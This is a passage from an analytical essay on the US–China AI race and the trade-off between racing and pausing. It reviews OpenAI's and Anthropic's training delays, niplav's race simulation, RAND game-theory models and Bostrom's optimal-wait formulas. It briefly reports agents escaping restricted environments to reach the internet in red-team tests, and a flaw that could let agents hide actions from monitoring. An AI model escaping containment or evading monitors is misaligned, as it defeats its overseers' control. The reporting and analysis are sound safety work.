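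OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI then fixed these flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found other weaknesses in an earlier review. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

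Eleven days is about 6% of a lead of six and a half months. OpenAI mostly used them to make escape harder, which is valuable but doesn't change what an agent would do if it got out. The company gave up more when it dropped the release of the successor to its leading model, GPT-6 Astra. Exame says the successor had done worse in safety tests. Withholding a model costs revenue but doesn't necessarily slow research, because a company can still use the model internally.

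Anthropic's delay was longer, and no incident forced it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would postpone the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders, and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Amodei called six weeks "substantial" (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Six weeks is about a fifth of the American lead over China and half of a three-month lead over another American company.

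This delay is the best evidence so far that a leading developer will give up some of its lead before an accident forces it to. It may also have cost Anthropic less than the company feared. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and its share price rose by almost 16% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently weren't alarmed. Still, Anthropic would need nearly nine such delays to gain one extra year.

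Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into more capable AI. Häggström thought this was extremely inadequate. He assumed, optimistically, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the level of capability he fears, so the waits would total 12 weeks. Amodei presented the rule as an experiment and a small first step, so its length is weak evidence of how far he would eventually go. But Greenblatt gave a 20% risk of takeover for a lead of about 12 weeks, and he assumed that the company would use it well.

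Both companies chose how long to wait and could stop waiting at any time. A common limit would restrict them more, but it would put each at less of a disadvantage, since its rivals would have to wait too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a limit in November, and Altman endorsed it. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to train models beyond a certain level until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he didn't say what the first limit should be or when it might start.

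Setting one would be hard. Pachocki suggested basing it partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But companies measure this on different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing its score. Until they agree on something better, each company has to decide alone how much of its lead to give up. Amodei says Anthropic will extend its delay if he isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. That decision will be harder if OpenAI, which resumed training in October, is about to overtake Anthropic.

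## What explicit models of the trade-off find

A few researchers have tried to settle the trade-off with a single calculation. They reach different answers, mainly because each leaves out something that another treats as decisive.

### A simulated race with China

In *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, the forum user niplav (2024) compared three American policies towards transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The United States could race China to build it, leave it to China, or try to persuade China and others to build it only through one multinational consortium. The comparison uses a scale much like the one here, with extinction worth 0 and a future led by the consortium worth 1.

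The method is a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks each uncertain input at random from a range that niplav thought plausible, calculates how good the future would be, and repeats this many thousands of times. The table gives the average of each range. The last column multiplies the value by the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

| Who builds it first | Risk of catastrophe | Value otherwise | Expected value |
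| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, in a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China, in a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China, after the United States withdraws | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Consortium | 2% | 1 | 0.98 |

In niplav's model, every AI catastrophe counts as 0, so takeover and extinction count the same. For timing, niplav used a range with a median of about 2037 for the United States and put China one year behind.

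niplav calculated a value of 0.754 for racing and 0.722 for leaving the field to China, having expected the opposite ranking. Trying to set up a consortium was worth 0.748 with a 10% chance of success and 0.774 with a 20% chance. niplav therefore concluded that trying to set up a consortium is better than racing if the chance of success is at least 20%. But niplav tried only those two chances, and linear interpolation between the results puts the break-even point at about 13%.

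The gap between American and Chinese wins is small because niplav expected nearly all governments to make poor use of the distant future. niplav also gave a 35% chance that the Americans in charge of the technology would stop listening to the public and keep all the power. The Chinese risk of catastrophe is higher because alignment gets less attention there, but niplav limited the difference because Beijing might act more coherently than Washington once convinced of the danger.

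### Which inputs produce the result

These averages don't require a simulation. If an American win is worth 0.855 and a Chinese one 0.64, an average of 0.754 means the United States wins only 53% of the time.

That is a small advantage for being a year ahead. It is small because niplav drew the two countries' dates separately, each from a range spanning decades, so a single run could make the technology easy for America to build and very hard for China, a flaw niplav pointed out. A commenter suggested putting China's date one year after America's, give or take a year. The United States would then win about 84% of the time, racing would be worth 0.82, and advocacy would need a 38% chance of success to beat it. niplav later linked the two dates and reported that the results barely changed, which suggests that China still won nearly half the time in the new version.

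One critic said that niplav had assumed the conclusion by writing that success at alignment depends mostly on how easy the problem is and little on effort. The critic argued that races are dangerous because they favour whoever puts in the least effort. niplav replied that the inputs do allow for this. In those inputs, China's risk falls from 20% to 15% without a race, and the consortium's risk is only 2%.

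This is true, but the critic still has a point because of how the inputs combine. In a race, America's 10% risk and China's 20% combine to give 14.7%. If America withdraws, the risk is China's 15% without a race. Withdrawing therefore doesn't reduce the risk in this model and only replaces American wins with Chinese ones. Racing and withdrawing would tie if China's risk without a race were about 11%.

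niplav's personal estimates would reverse the ranking. The published inputs were an attempt to take the view of a typical reader. niplav's own figure for the risk of catastrophe was about 60%, mostly from races, and about 45% if there was no race. With those risks and the other inputs unchanged, racing is worth about 0.35 and leaving the field to China about 0.47.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) weighs the same considerations without numbers and concludes that racing isn't in anyone's interest, partly because it makes nuclear conflict more likely and leaves safety researchers less able to do useful work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree with niplav mostly about how much danger a race adds, which is almost none under niplav's inputs.

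### Policies the simulation leaves out

In niplav's model, China always wins if the United States doesn't race. A commenter objected that China would probably slow down too, since each side goes faster when the other does. niplav agreed that some policies fall between racing and not racing, such as going more slowly while keeping a better than even chance of finishing first, but didn't know how to model them.

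The commenter suggested using one probability of an American win with racing and another without it. Suppose a slower American project has a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 10%, the same five-point cut that niplav gave China. Slowing down then beats racing if the United States still wins at least 18% of the time. If the American lead is worth more than niplav's method allowed, and racing would give the United States an 84% chance of winning, a slower project has to win about 55% of the time to beat racing.

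More importantly, niplav's model also assumes that the United States leaves the race to China even if advocacy fails. An advocate of an international project replied that America could keep competing until China signs, and that China would have no reason to sign if it knew America would never compete. If failed advocacy leads back to the race, advocacy is worth 0.754 plus something for any chance of success, so the 20% threshold disappears unless the campaign itself does harm. niplav answered that the analysis was aimed at people who want America to stop alone, and accepted that many supporters of a pause don't want that.

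Others wanted different options. One thought the United States should refuse to build the technology and threaten China with conventional force if China went ahead. Another said a committed pessimist might value a complete shutdown at more than 0.2, a consortium at less than that, and every other outcome at 0, which would make both options in niplav's main comparison worth 0 to that person.

The same commenter thought such a model gave false precision and that people might as well rank the outcomes. But a ranking can't show whether a 10% chance of a consortium is worth the risk of a Chinese win. niplav's numbers are guesses, but they were specific enough for strangers to find out which ones mattered.

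### Games between two rivals

niplav regretted leaving out game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses. The American research organisation RAND has since published two such models of the race to artificial general intelligence.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two identical countries. Each either keeps to a careful pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. The country that finishes first gets a payoff A and the other gets a smaller payoff B. If only one country accelerates, the careful one finishes first with probability x, which is below a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. When the other country is careful, accelerating pays if:

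**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c**

The left side is the extra chance of finishing first multiplied by what finishing first is worth. As an illustration, let A = 1, B = 0.4, x = 0.2 and c = 0.1. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Other country is careful | Other country accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay careful | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Accelerate | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Accelerating is better in both columns, so both countries do it and get 0.60, although each would get 0.70 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c rises to 0.3, accelerating alone yields only 0.58, so a country that trusts its rival to be careful will be careful too. If it expects the rival to accelerate, it should still accelerate. The problem is then one of trust, which inspections can help with.

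A modest increase in takeover risk may be enough to make accelerating a bad choice. Suppose an American-led future is worth 0.8, a Chinese-led one 0.6 and an AI takeover 0.1, and the risk of takeover is 30% if both countries are careful. If America could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 80% by accelerating while China stayed careful, it would benefit only if this added less than about six percentage points to the takeover risk. A government that cared mainly about its own power would value winning more and accept a greater risk.

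Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until one succeeds. Restraint can then last if it benefits countries more than accelerating does in the meantime and success in any one round is unlikely. With the numbers in the table and an advantage of 0.01 per round for restraint, countries that commit to one policy will choose restraint only while the chance of success per round is below about 11%. So an agreement is hardest to keep when the technology is close. This advantage for restraint is also doubtful, since a faster developer usually has better products to sell.

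*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a rivalry in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but if the two sides choose only once, the stable result is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce, repeated choices, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology to others.

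Root's basic game is bleaker than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because states carry out the sabotage instead of only threatening it, and give up the growth they could have had. Root is describing what self-interested players would do, not recommending it. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

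Root's last step also shows how much these results depend on whether governments believe in the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes this dependence explicit. It sorts rivalries by the gap in capability between the two states and by how bad a catastrophe would be, and sets the chance of a catastrophe at 15%. In some cases, both states accept that a race will probably end in ruin, but each fears the other's victory more. In others, both would prefer a joint pause and reject it only because the rival might cheat. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, self-interest favours a moratorium. States are most tempted to cut corners when their capabilities are equal.

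### How long to wait if only people now alive count

None of these totals accounts for delay. niplav guessed that a consortium would take about 20 years longer than an American developer in a race, but did not score the extra years. Those years could determine which option is better for people now alive. At the death rate that Bostrom assumes, only about 61% of them would survive a 20-year wait, so the consortium would be worth about 0.6 to them, less than the race, even if it were certain to happen.

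Bostrom works out how long such people should want to wait. Each year of delay, about 2.5% of them die of ordinary causes. Meanwhile, safety research cuts the risk that superintelligence kills everyone by some fixed proportion a year. If m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which the risk falls, his formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has come down to:

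**(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)**

If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should happen once the risk is below about 19%. If it falls by 50% a year, another year of research is worth more, so the threshold drops to about 3%. The resulting waits for several starting risks are below.

| Yearly fall in risk | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
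| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless for most starting risks, and very fast progress soon finishes the job. The longest waits come in between.

These are risks of death rather than takeover, and Bostrom notes that they can stand for the share of humanity expected to die. If a takeover would kill half of humanity on average, as Greenblatt roughly estimated, and the survivors lived as long as they would under aligned AI, a 40% takeover risk would count as a 20% risk here. With risk falling by 10% a year, using 20% instead of 40% shortens the best wait from about seven years to eight months.

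A critic found this way of counting absurd because the same arithmetic would favor killing almost 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would reject that trade, perhaps because they care how a benefit is shared as well as how large it is. The objection is weaker for a gamble that everyone faces equally, but a takeover that some people survive is closer to the critic's case.

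The waits also depend heavily on how people value their own future. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, someone who values all years of life equally should launch at once, while someone who values each year 3% less than the one before should wait 29 years. But if life with superintelligence would be twice as good as life now, the second person should also launch at once.

In a more detailed model, Bostrom lets the pace of safety research vary. He expects moderate progress until developers have a system they could launch, then some weeks or months of very rapid progress because they can study the system itself. About a year of fairly fast progress follows, and after that the easy gains run out. It is often worth hurrying to build the system, but in most of his cases the best plan is to pause for a few months or a few years once it exists.

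But this is also when Abraham and colleagues would expect restraint to be hardest to sustain. Bostrom thinks the least risky kind of pause is one in which the leading developer pauses until its lead runs out, because this needs no new enforcement body and ends when a competitor catches up. But a lead of a few months would be too short for many of the pauses he recommends. Longer pauses need governments, and he lists many ways such pauses could go wrong. For example, chips might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends.

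Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI development, a position he calls "abhorrent". Bostrom says the models don't by themselves support any policy. He also left out future generations, and including them changes the answer enormously.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against the danger that something else destroys humanity during the wait. If the danger from other causes is 5% a century and research cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI is about 0.5%. Reaching that level from 40% takes about 42 years, compared with a wait of seven years on Bostrom's approach. Few people expect safety research to keep up that pace for that long, so the real wait would probably end earlier and at a higher risk. Binder was surprised by how easily a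 risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than is good for humanity, so safety techniques that persuade them to launch may not always make the world safer.

The economists Growiec and Prettner reach a more cautious conclusion than Bostrom without relying on such distant stakes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks what a benevolent planner would do if AI could bring either enormous wealth or extinction. The planner would spend a great deal to reduce the risk and, if it could not be eliminated, would often choose not to build transformative AI. As in Chad Jones's model, the answer can change if wellbeing keeps rising with wealth, but even then the planner would spend a lot on safety.

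### Three strategies side by side

The next table treats takeover, extinction and the different kinds of human-led future as separate outcomes, which none of these models does. Its probabilities are illustrative. In the table, slowing down lowers the probability of takeover by ten percentage points and raises that of a Chinese-led future by the same amount. Trying to cooperate lowers the probability of takeover further, but the longer delay and the danger of conflict over cheating more than double the chance that all Earth-originating intelligence dies out.

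| Outcome | Value | Race | Slow down | Cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American-led | 0.8 | 45% | 45% | 15% |
| Chinese-led | 0.6 | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Joint control | 1 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| AI takeover | 0.1 | 42% | 32% | 28% |
| Total extinction | 0 | 3% | 3% | 7% |
| **Expected value** | | **0.462** | **0.512** | **0.608** |

Cooperating ranks first, slowing down second and racing last. The value of an American-led future doesn't affect whether slowing beats racing, because both give it a 45% chance. Compared with racing, slowing only shifts probability from an AI takeover to a Chinese-led future, so the two tie when a Chinese-led future is worth the same as a takeover, which is 0.1 with the other values unchanged.

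This may make slowing look easier to justify than it is, because slowing might also make America less likely to win. Each percentage point that moves from an American-led future to a Chinese-led one lowers the total by 0.002, so slowing could cut the chance of an American-led future from 45% to 20% before racing became equally good. If a Chinese-led future is worth only 0.4, slowing could cut that chance only to 37.5% before the two options were equal.

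Slowing is better than cooperating when joint control is worth less than 0.76, slightly below the value of an American-led future. Racing is better than cooperating only when joint control is worth less than about 0.64. Someone who expects an international project to be badly run, or easy for a dictator to capture, could well value joint control in this range.

The ranking also changes if cooperation is less likely to work. Cooperation loses its advantage over slowing if 11 percentage points of probability move from joint control to takeover, because takeover is then more likely than under a slowdown. Moving about ten points from joint control to extinction has the same effect, but it takes 24 points if they move to a Chinese-led future. Failed cooperation is therefore a much smaller loss if it ends in Chinese leadership than if it ends in a botched safety programme or a war.

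Here are the totals for some of the other views of the outcomes, with the probabilities unchanged. The five values are in the same order as in the table above.

| View | Values | Race | Slow down | Cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All human-led futures are equally good | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.550 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| A Chinese-led future is as bad as extinction | 0.9, 0, 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 0.447 | 0.437 | 0.363 |
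| Human rule is poor and AI rule is no worse | 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0 | 0.281 | 0.271 | 0.309 |
| Others would use the space we left | 0.8, 0.6, 1, 0.1, 0.35 | 0.473 | 0.523 | 0.633 |

On the first view, slowing and cooperating tie because both have a 35% chance of catastrophe. Racing is the best option only on the second view, and by 0.01, even though a Chinese-led future is as bad as extinction on that view. On the third view, racing beats slowing because an AI takeover is better than Chinese rule. That is a reason to worry less about AI, but not to think better of whoever wins the race.

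*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) objects that Aschenbrenner's plan risks a preventive war by China and dictatorship in the United States. The table still omits both dangers, among other things that matter. If the threat of war moves four percentage points of probability from an American-led future to extinction, the score for racing falls to 0.43. If the danger of dictatorship lowers the value of an American-led future to 0.6, racing and slowing each lose 0.09, while cooperating loses only 0.03.

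For anyone who counts only people now alive, delay weakens the case for cooperating. At the death rate Bostrom uses, cooperating becomes worse than slowing if it takes about seven years longer, and worse than racing if it takes about 11 years longer. At niplav's guess of 20 years, cooperating would rank last of the three.

The United States can choose either of the other two strategies by itself, but cooperation requires rivals to agree, and they may refuse. The column for cooperating describes what might happen once they have agreed. If failed talks would lead straight back to a race, seeking an agreement is better than slowing down alone only if the talks have at least a 34% chance of success. If the United States would slow down anyway after failed talks, any chance of success would be enough.
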